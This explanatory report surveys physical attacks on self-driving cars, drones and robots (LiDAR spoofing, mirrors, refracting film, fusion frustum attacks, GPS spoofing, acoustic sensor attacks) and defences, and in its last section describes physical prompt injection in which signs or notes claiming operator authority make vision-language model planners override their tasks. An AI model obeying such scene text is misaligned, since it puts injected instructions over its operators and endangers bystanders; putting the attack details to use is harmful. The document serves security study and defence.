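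The team used the adaptive attack on the AT128, which has fingerprinting. At 20–30 metres, near the car's braking distance, the detector performed so poorly that it missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it. The test shows that the attack works at longer range, but it cannot show whether fingerprinting protects a car at 20–30 metres.

In these runs, a person drove the car on a straight, flat private road. The team made four runs at each speed and knew the height of the LiDAR in advance. The parts for the attack device cost about $2,300, and the laboratory instruments and a laptop cost roughly $11,400 more.

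In separate closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions change what it senses next, the open-source driving software Autoware.ai controlled a small vehicle with an older LiDAR. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but ran into it at no more than 5 km/h under the removal attack. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of an injected wall and stayed there throughout the attack.

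No test combined high speed, a modern LiDAR and driving software in control. Robotaxi companies may also have undisclosed defences. In a keynote listed in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), André Weimerskirch of Block Harbor Cybersecurity said that confirmed security incidents involving cars remain largely limited to theft and engine tuning. A roadside laser attack by a skilled and determined attacker is therefore plausible, but less likely than the traffic cones and slashed tyres that robotaxis already face.

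### Interference, mirrors and tape

An attacker can also disturb a LiDAR's electronics with electromagnetic interference. Khan and colleagues list studies, including EMI-LiDAR (2023) and PhantomLiDAR (2025), in which interference created false objects or hid real ones. The interference acts on the circuits, so an optical filter in front of the sensor does not block it. Manufacturers can shield the electronics. A LiDAR could also take measurements when it has sent no pulse, since any "echo" must then be false.

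Mirrors can make a LiDAR detect false objects or miss real ones. A beam that hits a mirror travels on to some other object and returns by the same route. The software calculates the object's position as if the beam had gone straight, so it places the object behind the mirror. A tilted mirror can also deflect the beam away from a real obstacle, so that the LiDAR fails to detect it. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, presented mirrors as a cheap alternative to lasers for such attacks. In the version for the 2026 VehicleSec symposium, they report that a mirror of 0.18 square metres, costing under $60, produced a false "vehicle" detection with 74% confidence. In tests on a full-size driving system, mirrors triggered emergency braking.

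Pulse fingerprinting cannot detect mirrors, because the reflected light carries the correct fingerprint. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes a defence based on brightness instead. In real recordings, the false objects were 14–17% as bright as the background at the same distance. When the researchers roughly doubled that brightness to imitate an attacker who knows the defence, the defence still caught the false object in all 18 simulated drives. If a real object stood next to the false one, the defence deleted at most 7.2% of a pedestrian's points and 1.2% of a car's. These losses should rarely matter, because results from Sato and colleagues suggest that an attacker must remove at least 95% of a pedestrian's points to fool a detector completely.

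The newest method is sticking a transparent film over a camera or LiDAR to bend light by a fixed angle. Researchers from the Technical University of Munich tested this "perspective-shift attack" in a laboratory and on a research vehicle, and their paper won the best-paper award at the 2026 VehicleSec symposium. A 20° shift seriously disrupted both camera-based lane detection and the LiDAR software that tracks the vehicle's own motion. The researchers warn that this could steer a car into the opposite lane.

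With a 20° shift, an object 20 metres straight ahead appears almost 7 metres to one side, roughly two lane widths. The film barely reduced the confidence of object detectors, so a monitor that only watches for low confidence would miss the shift. Laskov (2026) notes in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to touch the car to apply the film, but can reach both sensors from outside. An operator can inspect the sensors before each shift, and the car can compare the positions of fixed objects across its sensors. If the film covers only one sensor, every object that sensor detects will be off by the same angle.

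### Does combining sensors protect a car?

Sensor fusion works in two main ways. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed data before a network detects objects, for example by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system then matches the results. A common test projects the LiDAR's 3D box onto the camera image and accepts the match if the projected box overlaps enough with the camera's box.

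How a system resolves disagreements between its sensors matters as much as how many sensors it has. Suppose a LiDAR normally misses 1% of pedestrians and a camera misses 2%, with independent errors. An attacker then uses a laser to hide 96% of pedestrians from the LiDAR.

| Rule | Pedestrians missed, no attack | Pedestrians missed, LiDAR attacked | Does a false object in the LiDAR data alone cause braking? |
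|---|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor detects something | 0.02% | 1.9% | Yes |
| Brake only if both sensors agree | 3.0% | 96.1% | No |

A simple fusion rule can therefore protect well against removal or injection, but not both. The benefit also depends on how well the sensor that is not under attack is working. If the camera misses 30% of pedestrians at night, the rule that brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian misses 29% during the attack.

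Research on real fusion software partly supports the claim that combining sensors protects against attacks. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, found that earlier LiDAR injection attacks failed once the system also used a camera. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) reports that attacks on the camera alone had little effect on cars with several sensors, and identifies the LiDAR as the critical component.

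Hallyburton and colleagues then found an attack that fusion does not stop. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly. A car 1.8 metres wide at 20 metres looks as wide to the camera as an object 1.35 metres wide at 15 metres. An attacker can therefore inject LiDAR points in front of or behind a real car, inside the region that the car occupies in the camera's view. The projected LiDAR box still overlaps the camera's box, so the match succeeds and the car appears at the wrong distance. The researchers call this a frustum attack because the region is shaped like a frustum, a pyramid without its tip.

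Duke University's *WARNING* explains that a few such points can shift a car's apparent position by several metres. Duke's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the attack worked on six kinds of perception software, some using only LiDAR and some using both cameras and LiDAR.

Other attacks target several sensors at once. *Poster* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes physical-world attacks that make an object invisible to both camera and LiDAR. Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues in which physical objects evaded the cross-checks between camera, LiDAR and radar by interfering with all three together.

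Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, only seven attack sensor fusion, and several of those manipulate a single sensor. Only 15 of the 48 include real-world tests. Many papers recommend fusion as a remedy for the weakness they report, often without testing whether it works.

Khan and colleagues also propose an attack that combines an infrared image for the camera with false points for the LiDAR. They tested it only in simulation, by pasting pictures of pedestrians and clusters of points into recorded driving scenes. In their example, the detection software, PointPillars, reported a false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car. They call PointPillars a fusion model, but elsewhere in the paper they list it among detectors that use only LiDAR. If it ignored the camera image, the false LiDAR points alone produced the result, and the experiment did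 not test fusion.

### False reports from other vehicles

Cars can also exchange data by radio, so one car can learn about a hazard that only another can see. Some messages contain the sender's position and speed. Others may contain detected objects or sensor data, which the receiving car can combine with its own data as if it had an extra sensor. Digital signatures let cars reject messages from outsiders, but they do not show that the content is true, so someone who controls a car with valid credentials can still sign a false report.

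USENIX's 2026 programme includes two detectors for this problem. MIRAGE, from Purdue University, checks emergency-braking warnings against the sender's later positions. A car that brakes from 20 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared covers 16 metres in the next second. If its reported positions show that it still covered 20 metres, the warning is probably false. In simulation, MIRAGE caught 88.3% of false warnings, with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. It also limits how hard the receiving car brakes in case a false warning gets through, and it reduced average braking severity by 75%.

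CARdea, from a team led by Clemson University, first runs a statistical check that takes 0.1 milliseconds and finds up to 98% of abnormal messages. It then passes unclear cases to a larger model. These results come from 108 hours of simulated messages.

A receiving car can also compare reports from several vehicles. If three cars can see the same junction and only one reports an obstacle, the receiving car can reject that report. This fails if one attacker poses as many vehicles, known as a Sybil attack. The car then has to check the reports against a source the attacker does not control. Researchers at Columbia University did this for navigation apps by checking reported traffic against New York street cameras, and detected 91.5% of moderate simulated attacks.

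Agreement checks are weakest where shared data is most useful. If only one car can see behind a parked lorry, no other source can confirm or contradict its report. An unconfirmed report may justify slowing down but not an emergency stop.

### What each safeguard catches and misses

| Safeguard | Catches | Misses | How it fails in normal driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency over time | False objects that flicker or jump | False objects that move plausibly; real objects hidden from the start | Reacts late when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van |
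| Consistency in space | False objects that do not block the beams behind them | Points placed next to a real car | Glass, fences and bushes let part of the beam through |
| Cross-sensor checks | Objects that appear in only one sensor's data | Frustum attacks; objects built to deceive several sensors | Darkness, fog or glare blinds one sensor; a knock moves another out of alignment |
| Sensor authentication | Pulses from other lasers that lack the right fingerprint | Mirrors, tape, relayed pulses and very rapid pulses | A nearby reflective sign can overload the receiver and distort the pulse strengths |

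Checking an object over several scans delays the car's reaction. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second needs 0.3 seconds to collect three more scans, and a car at 60 km/h travels 5 metres in that time. Hallyburton and colleagues also showed that an attacker can keep false points consistent over time, which causes errors in object tracking and leads to dangerous driving decisions. Their attack evaded three specialised defences, CARLO, SVF and ShadowCatcher, so passing a check does not prove that an object is real.

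Cross-sensor checks depend on accurate clocks. At 60 km/h, a timing difference of 50 milliseconds between two sensors shifts a stationary object by 0.8 metres. A strict check therefore raises false alarms, but loosening it can let attacks go undetected. *What Would Trojans Do?* proposes a monitor that estimates how likely a given disagreement is, together with a fusion method that tracks objects separately for each sensor before combining the results, which makes it easier to see which sensor has changed.

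Teams without a laser laboratory can test some of these checks on *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name. It adds false points to recorded driving data or removes real ones at rates that Sato and colleagues measured. The recordings do not change when the software reacts, so the benchmark measures model errors but not whether a car would crash.

High-frequency removal leaves a random pattern of points that Sato and colleagues expect software to detect easily, but detecting the attack does not reveal a pedestrian it has hidden. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that the scrambled point cloud keeps almost no information about the scene, and proposes reconstructing the point cloud from the full light signal that the sensor records before it calculates points. Until cars can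 do this, they need a safe response to a blinded LiDAR, such as slowing down and relying on cameras and radar. If cars always stop instead, an attacker can easily use this to block a road.

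## From a false reading to a wrong movement

A sensor error matters only if it changes how a machine moves. Between the sensor and the wheels or rotors, other software can discard the error, correct it or make it worse. Researchers seldom test which of these happens. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 highly relevant papers on attacks that make the whole vehicle fail. They define failure as any departure from the vehicle's functional or safety requirements, so a needless stop counts as well as a crash.

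The same error can have different results in different machines. The table gives typical outcomes, judged from how each machine steers and stops.

| Error | Car | Drone | Ground robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real obstacle goes undetected | Collision, if the car detects it too late to brake | Collision, if it is on the flight path | Collision, usually at low speed |
| A false obstacle appears | Braking or a stop, if it is near the planned path | A detour or hovering | A detour or a stop |
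| The position is wrong by a metre | The car may cross a lane line | Often nothing in open air; a collision near a building | A missed doorway or a scraped shelf |
| The rotation reading is wrong | Often little, because wheels and maps provide a check | Possible loss of control within seconds | A wrong heading until another sensor corrects it |

### The error-propagation graph

In *SoK*, the 2025 review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues trace each attack with a System Error Propagation Graph. Each node is a physical attack, an error in one part of the software, or a physical consequence such as a collision. An arrow from one node to another means the first can cause the second. An arrow can have a condition, such as "the LiDAR outweighs the other sensors". An attack has a physical effect only if every condition holds along at least one path from the attack to a physical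 consequence.

Each node also has attributes. The four most useful are:

| Attribute | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The attacker cannot control the error | The attacker controls it reliably |
| Continuity | The error lasts one frame | The error appears in every frame |
| Intensity | The error looks like an ordinary fault | The error far exceeds ordinary faults |
| Distance from the vehicle | Close enough to force an immediate reaction | Too far away to affect the vehicle directly |

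Rules connect these values. An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most medium continuity. Object tracking, which links detections of the same object over time, can raise continuity to high by filling in the frames where the attack fails. An error needs medium continuity to corrupt tracking but high continuity to corrupt prediction. Only an error close to a moving vehicle can cause hard braking or a collision.

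The graph contains no probabilities, so a team can use it to decide what to test but not to estimate how often an attack would work. Fifteen security researchers each reviewed the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated it correct or largely correct on each of six measures, but only 53% approved of how it represents uncertainty. The method also leaves out end-to-end driving networks.

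### How a distant false car causes hard braking

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the graph with a LiDAR attack that creates a false vehicle. In the direct path through the graph, the false vehicle appears just ahead and triggers emergency braking. This is often impractical because it is difficult to create a convincing object within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR. In the other path, the false vehicle appears farther away and moves. Tracking estimates its speed, prediction extends its movement into the car's path, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted conflict, so the attacker doesn't need to create an object at close range.

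Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and the attacker creates a false vehicle 25 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side of the car's path. In each scan, ten times a second, the false vehicle appears 0.2 metres closer to the path. The tracker calculates a sideways speed of 2 metres per second, and the prediction software places the vehicle in the car's path 1.5 seconds later. By then the car would have travelled 22.5 metres and be 2.5 metres away. To stop within 25 metres it must brake at

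15² / (2 × 25) = 4.5 metres per second squared

which is hard braking. It may start while the false vehicle is still outside the lane.

The attack fails if the false vehicle flickers or jumps, because the tracker then cannot calculate a steady speed. An attack that works on three research models connected in sequence may also fail on a complete system because of details in its software. For example, Baidu's open-source driving system Apollo uses its neural prediction network only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings, and it smooths each object's path first.

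Later stages can also enlarge an error. In tests on recorded drives, Zhang and colleagues switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history, and the prediction for that car disappeared. In another test, an error of less than a metre in the vehicle's estimate of its own position made the software predict that another car would accelerate towards it. These tests did not include a planner that reacted, so they show how errors spread but not whether a car would crash.

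### False satellite signals

Satellite positioning is open to attack because civilian GPS signals are neither encrypted nor authenticated. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) explains that a receiver can lock on to an attacker's signals if they are stronger than the real ones. A careful attacker first imitates the real signals and then gradually shifts the reported position. If the false position drifts to the left of the planned route, the vehicle steers right to compensate and ends up to the right of the route.

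*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) reports that GPS spoofing interfered with the missions of US Customs and Border Protection drones near the Mexican border. Small drones usually have too few sensors to cross-check GPS readings thoroughly, so they rely on simple signal checks that a sophisticated attacker can evade.

Self-driving cars are harder to mislead in this way. They need to know their position to within a lane, so they combine satellite data with motion sensors and with LiDAR or camera views matched to a detailed map. An attacker can usually control the false position only to within metres. But research that Zhang and colleagues review found that an attacker can push a car off the road by exploiting moments when the satellite reading outweighs the better sensors.

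### Sound against motion sensors

Drones depend much more on fast motion sensing. A quadcopter is unstable without constant correction, and the flight software PX4 runs its fastest control loop about 400 times a second. That loop relies on gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and accelerometers. Sound at the right frequency can shake the tiny mechanical parts inside both sensors, which then register the vibration as movement.

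If a drone's gyroscope reports a false rotation of 10° per second for one second and no other sensor corrects it, the flight software tilts the drone 10° to compensate. If the drone holds its height at that angle, it accelerates sideways at 9.8 × tan 10° ≈ 1.7 metres per second squared and drifts about 3.5 metres in two seconds. A car with the same false reading still has four wheels on the ground, and its wheel sensors and map contradict the reading. Most ground robots also have wheel sensors and can stop safely while they recalculate their position.

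Sound attacks need a well-aimed source close to the sensor, and background noise or the sensor's mounting can make them fail. Flight controllers such as Pixhawk use several motion sensors that resonate at different frequencies, so one tone is less likely to disturb them all. Sound can also disturb a camera's image stabiliser, which then blurs the picture by compensating for movement that didn't happen.

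### LiDAR attacks on map matching

Many self-driving vehicles find their position by matching each LiDAR scan to a map or to earlier scans. A point on a flat surface mainly fixes the vehicle's position at right angles to that surface. If rotation is left out, the total constraint is

*H* = sum over all points *i* of *nᵢ* *nᵢ*ᵀ

where *nᵢ* is the direction at right angles to the surface at point *i*. Suppose 100 points lie on walls along the road and 5 on a wall that faces the vehicle. *H* is then 100 in the sideways direction and 5 in the forward direction. An attacker who removes those 5 points leaves nothing to fix how far along the road the vehicle is, even though 95% of the scan is intact.

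*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) used this principle to find where an attack on map matching would do most damage. One laser can affect a sector of about 80°, so the attack works best where the important points lie in one direction, as they often do in open areas. In simulation, a removal attack from a location chosen this way caused an average position error of 14.1 metres, compared with 1.1 metres from random locations.

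The team then attacked a moving ground vehicle from up to 50 metres away. Depending on the matching software, removing points shifted the estimated position by 4.2 to 8.4 metres, and adding false points shifted it by 2.8 to 4.8 metres. An error of 0.29 metres can make a car touch the lane line on a local road.

These errors are probably larger than a robotaxi's would be, because the vehicle located itself with LiDAR alone and the team limited the sensor's range to 50 metres. Nagata and colleagues recommend adding motion sensors or satellite positioning, and they expect pulse fingerprinting to help. Operators can also use the team's vulnerability score to find weak spots on a fixed route, but a low score does not guarantee safety. At places that scored just below the suggested warning level, false points still caused an average error of 7.7 metres in one of the three programs.

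### Why hidden stop signs had little effect

A closed-loop test shows whether such errors change what a vehicle does. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, ran one on published attacks that hide stop signs. They filmed printed signs from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then fed detections at those rates to a simulated car with an object tracker, a planner from Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot.

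The strongest attack, RP2, had an average success rate of 71% across the distances, yet no attack made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. This result covers only cases in which the car stopped for an unaltered sign. The 71% was misleading because five of the nine distance bands counted as almost complete successes, although the detector could not find even an unaltered sign that far away. At close range, RP2 worked much less often.

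Tracking accounts for the rest of the gap, much as sign memory does in commercial cars. A tracker deletes an object only after it has been missing for several frames in a row. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding a sign in each frame, independently of the others, the chance of six misses in a row is 0.9⁶, or 53%, and the chance of 40 is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. Wang, Luo and colleagues examined tracker settings that included both deletion limits.

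The researchers then designed attacks for the distances at which the car has to decide whether to brake. The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average and reached 100% in three of six combinations of attack and speed. The original result also depended on the car's settings. When they varied the tracker and the braking strength at 35 mph, one of the original attacks caused violations in 18% of runs on average.

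The finding does not extend to all hidden objects either. A published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from detectors caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs without any redesign. Against one detector, it hid the pedestrian in 86% of frames at 15–20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake.

### Stopping a car is easier than steering it

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three complete driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in a driving simulator. The programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, use cameras but not LiDAR. The attacker knew the vision model but not the rest of the program, and could place one printed patch at each of two locations, a straight road and a right turn.

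Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. A patch of random noise did not stop TCP, so the effect came from the optimised pattern. Patches designed to steer the car changed the direction that the models in TCP and NEAT calculated, but the cars stayed in their lanes. Both programs follow the next GPS point on the route if the model's direction differs too much from it. They also pass the model's output through a conventional controller, which smooths it into steering commands.

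When the researchers switched off TCP's GPS rules, the steering attack succeeded. NEAT still resisted the attack, probably because of its controller. In at least 30% of locations in the simulated town, TCP's rules alone made steering attacks impossible. This protection depends on a correct GPS position, so an attacker who can falsify GPS could use the same rules to attack the car. The simulator did not light the patches realistically, which made them easier to optimise than real prints.

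### Why other tests found falls of 99%

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD2*, attacked two stronger driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, which combine cameras with LiDAR. Both drove a 1,130-metre route in dense simulated traffic. The attacks altered only the camera images, by adding blur (as from sound), coloured stripes (as from electromagnetic interference) or false objects. The score is

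driving score = percentage of route completed × penalty

The penalty starts at 1 and shrinks with each offence. The program multiplies it by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, for example. Blur had the clearest effect:

| Frames blurred | Transfuser score | Interfuser score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
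| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

With every frame blurred, Transfuser completed 65% of the route, and its penalty of 0.0019 was equivalent to about twelve collisions with vehicles. Under continuous strong stripes it got a similar score, 0.26, because the car got stuck after about 3 metres, although it committed no listed offence. A single score therefore cannot distinguish a dangerous car from a blocked one. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts blocked cars, collisions and departures from the road separately.

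The smaller differences between Sahu and colleagues' results are unreliable because they come from one route. Interfuser scored 100 under some attacks but lower with no attack, because it then drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Transfuser kept a perfect score when strong stripes appeared in every fourth frame, but fell to 21.6 when they appeared in every eleventh.

These results differ from those for stop signs mainly because the attacker controls more. A sticker affects one object and works only at some distances, so the tracker can bridge gaps in detection. Continuous blur damages the whole view for the entire drive. It needs no precision, but a real attacker would have to keep a sound source close to every camera for more than a kilometre, so the 99% fall is a worst case.

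False data from another vehicle can delay braking. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), researchers altered shared perception data so that a stopped vehicle seemed to be just outside the lane. The car receiving the data braked late in 4 of 10 simulated cases. In the worst of these, it was still moving at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact.

### Checks against the laws of motion

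A vehicle can reject readings that are physically impossible. If a satellite receiver reports a sideways jump of 5 metres in a tenth of a second, the software can ignore it. A slow drift is harder to detect. Suppose the software updates its position once a second and moves its estimate by a fraction *k* of the gap between the reading and the estimate. If the false offset grows by *v* metres a second, the gap settles at

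*g* = *v* / *k*

With *v* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.1, the gap stays at 2 metres, so an alarm set at 5 metres never sounds, even though the position is about 10 metres wrong after a minute. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* notes that most defences for single drones ignore offsets of up to about 10 metres, because ordinary GPS errors look the same. That may be safe for a drone flying alone but not for a swarm in close formation. Adding up small differences over time reveals slower drifts, but the alarm sounds later.

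An independent position source limits how large the position error can get, as well as how fast it can grow. A car can use its map, and a drone can compare its camera view with satellite photographs. Drones in a swarm can also measure their distances from each other, but those distances do not change if an attacker shifts the whole swarm equally, so they cannot be used to detect the attack. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) therefore proposes absolute anchors, which are position references outside the swarm.

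### Recovery after an attack

Once a vehicle detects an attack, it can ignore the affected sensor and use an estimate in place of its readings. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes a system that compares a drone's control commands with its GPS readings. If they disagree, the system replaces the measured altitude with one predicted from a physical model and returns the drone to a safe height. The system works slightly better if it can identify the affected sensor and keep using the others.

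Such an estimate soon becomes inaccurate. A constant acceleration error of 0.1 metres per second squared causes a position error of 5 metres after 10 seconds and 45 metres after 30. Recovery therefore gives a drone time to land but not to complete a long mission. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) found that common filter-based methods perform worse in long attacks and when several sensors give false readings. Its own method did better, but the researchers tested it only on a simulated pole balanced on a cart.

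Developers can also train the flight controller on attacks. *ARMOR* (2025) reports that an ordinary learned controller crashed in every run under GPS or gyroscope attacks. ARMOR's controller completed 88% of missions on average across attacks on five kinds of sensor, compared with 83% for an earlier robust controller.

### When the safe stop is the target

If recovery fails, the last safeguard is a minimal-risk stop, which ends the trip in the safest way still available. A ground robot can usually stop where it is. A car should leave the traffic lane first, which requires working perception. A drone has to land, and an automatic return to base is dangerous if its position estimate is wrong.

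*Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) shows that an attacker can also deliberately make a car stop. In one case, a car has to pass a parked vehicle, but another object in front of that vehicle makes the planner treat it as part of a traffic queue. A cardboard box beside the road can be enough to make the car wait permanently. As with the traffic cones in Denver, a better detector would not help.

A stopped car can also endanger people outside it. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator is pressing developers to stop driverless cars from obstructing emergency services. An attacker who can stop a car at a chosen place could cause the same harm, although the reported cases were not attacks.

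Developers can reduce the risk with a graded response. The car first slows down, as it would for a blinded LiDAR, then moves out of the lane, and stops completely only if it has to. If it waits longer than a set time, it can alert remote staff, who check the scene and authorise a way round. A car that resumes too readily may drive into a real obstacle, so tests should record collisions as well as the number and length of needless stops.

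## Vehicles and robots guided by vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers connect such models to cars, drones and robots because the models can handle situations that nobody programmed them for, such as a handwritten detour sign. This also lets attackers place written instructions in front of the camera that the machine may follow, which gives them a new option besides hiding objects or creating false ones.

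### From images and instructions to movement

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe the usual structure. An image encoder *f*ᵥ turns the picture *I* into lists of numbers, a second component *f*ₜ does the same for the written prompt *p*, and a language model *f*ₗ processes both together:

*y* = *f*ₗ(*f*ᵥ(*I*), *f*ₜ(*p*))

A planner outputs *y* as text, either a command such as "brake" or a list of steps, and a conventional controller carries it out. The research driving agent DriveLM takes six camera images, asks the model a series of questions about the scene, and ends with a single action. A vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs movements directly. Some models output both text and movements, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which write a short explanation and produce a path for the car.

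This structure explains why text in a scene can act as a command. The operator's instruction and the words on a poster reach the language model as the same kind of numbers, with no reliable label of their source. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call the result "trust boundary confusion" in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*. A developer can't solve this by discarding all text in the scene, because a "Road Closed" sign should override an instruction to drive ahead. In this kind of attack, the model reads the text correctly but gives it too much authority, whereas in a conventional sign attack the software misses or misreads the sign.

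Models differ in how readily they follow text in images. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that typed attacks were about five times as effective as attacks written in images on GPT-4o and about twice as effective on Claude. The two kinds were about equally effective on Qwen3-VL and Mistral.

### Which vehicles use these models

The Chinese car maker XPENG began the full rollout of its second-generation VLA system in production cars on 22 September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). A smaller version, trained to imitate the full model, has run in some cars since September and is due to reach older cars with Nvidia chips from December, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *小鹏汽车：第二代VLA蒸馏版12月首批推送双Orin-X车型* (2026). XPENG has also tested the system in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and plans to begin global deliveries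 in the first half of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展* (2026).

The model assists the driver, who still has to supervise and sometimes take over. XPENG reports that the smaller version cut driver takeovers per 100 km on minor roads by 28%. In a newer function, the model assesses the traffic ahead when the driver releases the accelerator. It passes the result to a vehicle controller, which combines it with the pedal position and the hardware's limits to set the deceleration, as the technology site IT之家 explains in *行业首次：小鹏2026科技日将首发「图灵AI共驾」，把智能辅助驾驶能力赋能于人驾* (2026).

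There is less evidence about robots on sale. Monika (2026) reports in *XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture, advancing AI across vehicles and robots* that XPENG presented a shared architecture for vehicles and robots on 25 November, but this does not show that customers' robots already run vision-language models. Burbano and colleagues note that several commercial drone controllers let developers connect general-purpose models.

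Most experiments with scene text used general-purpose models as planners, so their results apply best to drones and robots built that way. The results apply only loosely to XPENG's cars. XPENG says its model links perception, decisions and vehicle control, so it seems to output movements directly rather than a written plan.

### Signs that redirect a vehicle

CHAI (command hijacking against embodied AI) is an attack that uses readable signs to change a model's decisions. Burbano and colleagues used software to search for wording and colours that work across many views of a scene, so one sign remains effective as the vehicle moves.

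The attacker can show the vehicle a sign but cannot touch the vehicle or break into its software. The attacker doesn't know the model's weights, but can query the model and knows both the task and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). An outsider would rarely know this much about a robotaxi, but could more plausibly know it about a drone that uses a public model and whose prompt has leaked.

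The team tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and InternVL2.5-8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 81.8% of tests on DriveLM and 72.8% of tests in which a drone chose a roof for an emergency landing. For CloudTrack, which uses a drone to find a vehicle from a description, the paper reports success rates of up to 95.5%, but the averages in its results table are 92.0% and 92.5%. The next table shows results on images that the search had not used. "No sign" is how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer when no sign was present.

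| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, attack | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a vehicle | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL's driving result is weaker than it looks, because the model chose the attacker's action a third of the time even when no sign was present. The attack raised that rate by only 18 percentage points.

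The team also printed signs for a small robotic car in a university building. Another vehicle blocked the car's path, and the attack succeeded if the model told the car to proceed. With GPT-4o, this happened 87.8% of the time when the sign was on the obstacle and 92.5% when it was beside the route, compared with 4.3% without a sign. The corresponding figures for InternVL were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%. In one case, GPT-4o's answer mentioned a possible collision but still cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to move. In a closed-loop simulation, a drone chose the safe roof every time without the attack, but chose the hazardous one in 92% of runs with it.

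The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, poorly chosen words in optimised colours worked 6.3% of the time, well-chosen words in plain colours worked 25.5% of the time, and the full attack, which combined well-chosen words with optimised colours, worked 72.8% of the time. A casual attacker is therefore much less likely to succeed than someone who can query the model repeatedly. The attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so bystanders may not understand the sign.

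The DriveLM tests used still photographs from real streets, and nobody tried the signs on a full-size car. The tests are strong evidence against letting a general-purpose model control a vehicle unchecked, but they do not show how often the signs would fool cars on sale.

### Notes in a robot's workspace

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested simpler attacks that needed no search. They placed 20 different printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, and sent photographs to three models. The notes produced the attacker's chosen outcome in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless greeting never did. The arm did not move, so the tests measured only planning errors.

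Notes that looked like generic labels always failed. Notes that claimed to come from an operator, the system or a safety authority worked in 57–80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the wording of the robot's task. Making the task more detailed did not help. When it included the full sorting rule, the notes' overall success rate on Gemini rose to 41.2%, partly because some notes could then replace that rule.

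In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The success rate is therefore roughly

*P*(success) = *P*(mentions the note) × *P*(obeys it, if mentioned)

| Model | Mentions the note | Obeys it, if mentioned | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

GPT-4o resisted mainly because it overlooked the notes, which is poor protection because a larger or better-placed note might be harder to miss. Qwen more often mentioned a note but still followed the operator's instructions.

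Newer models are still vulnerable. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports that attacks using text in images, adapted to each model through repeated queries, succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests did not involve vehicles or robots.

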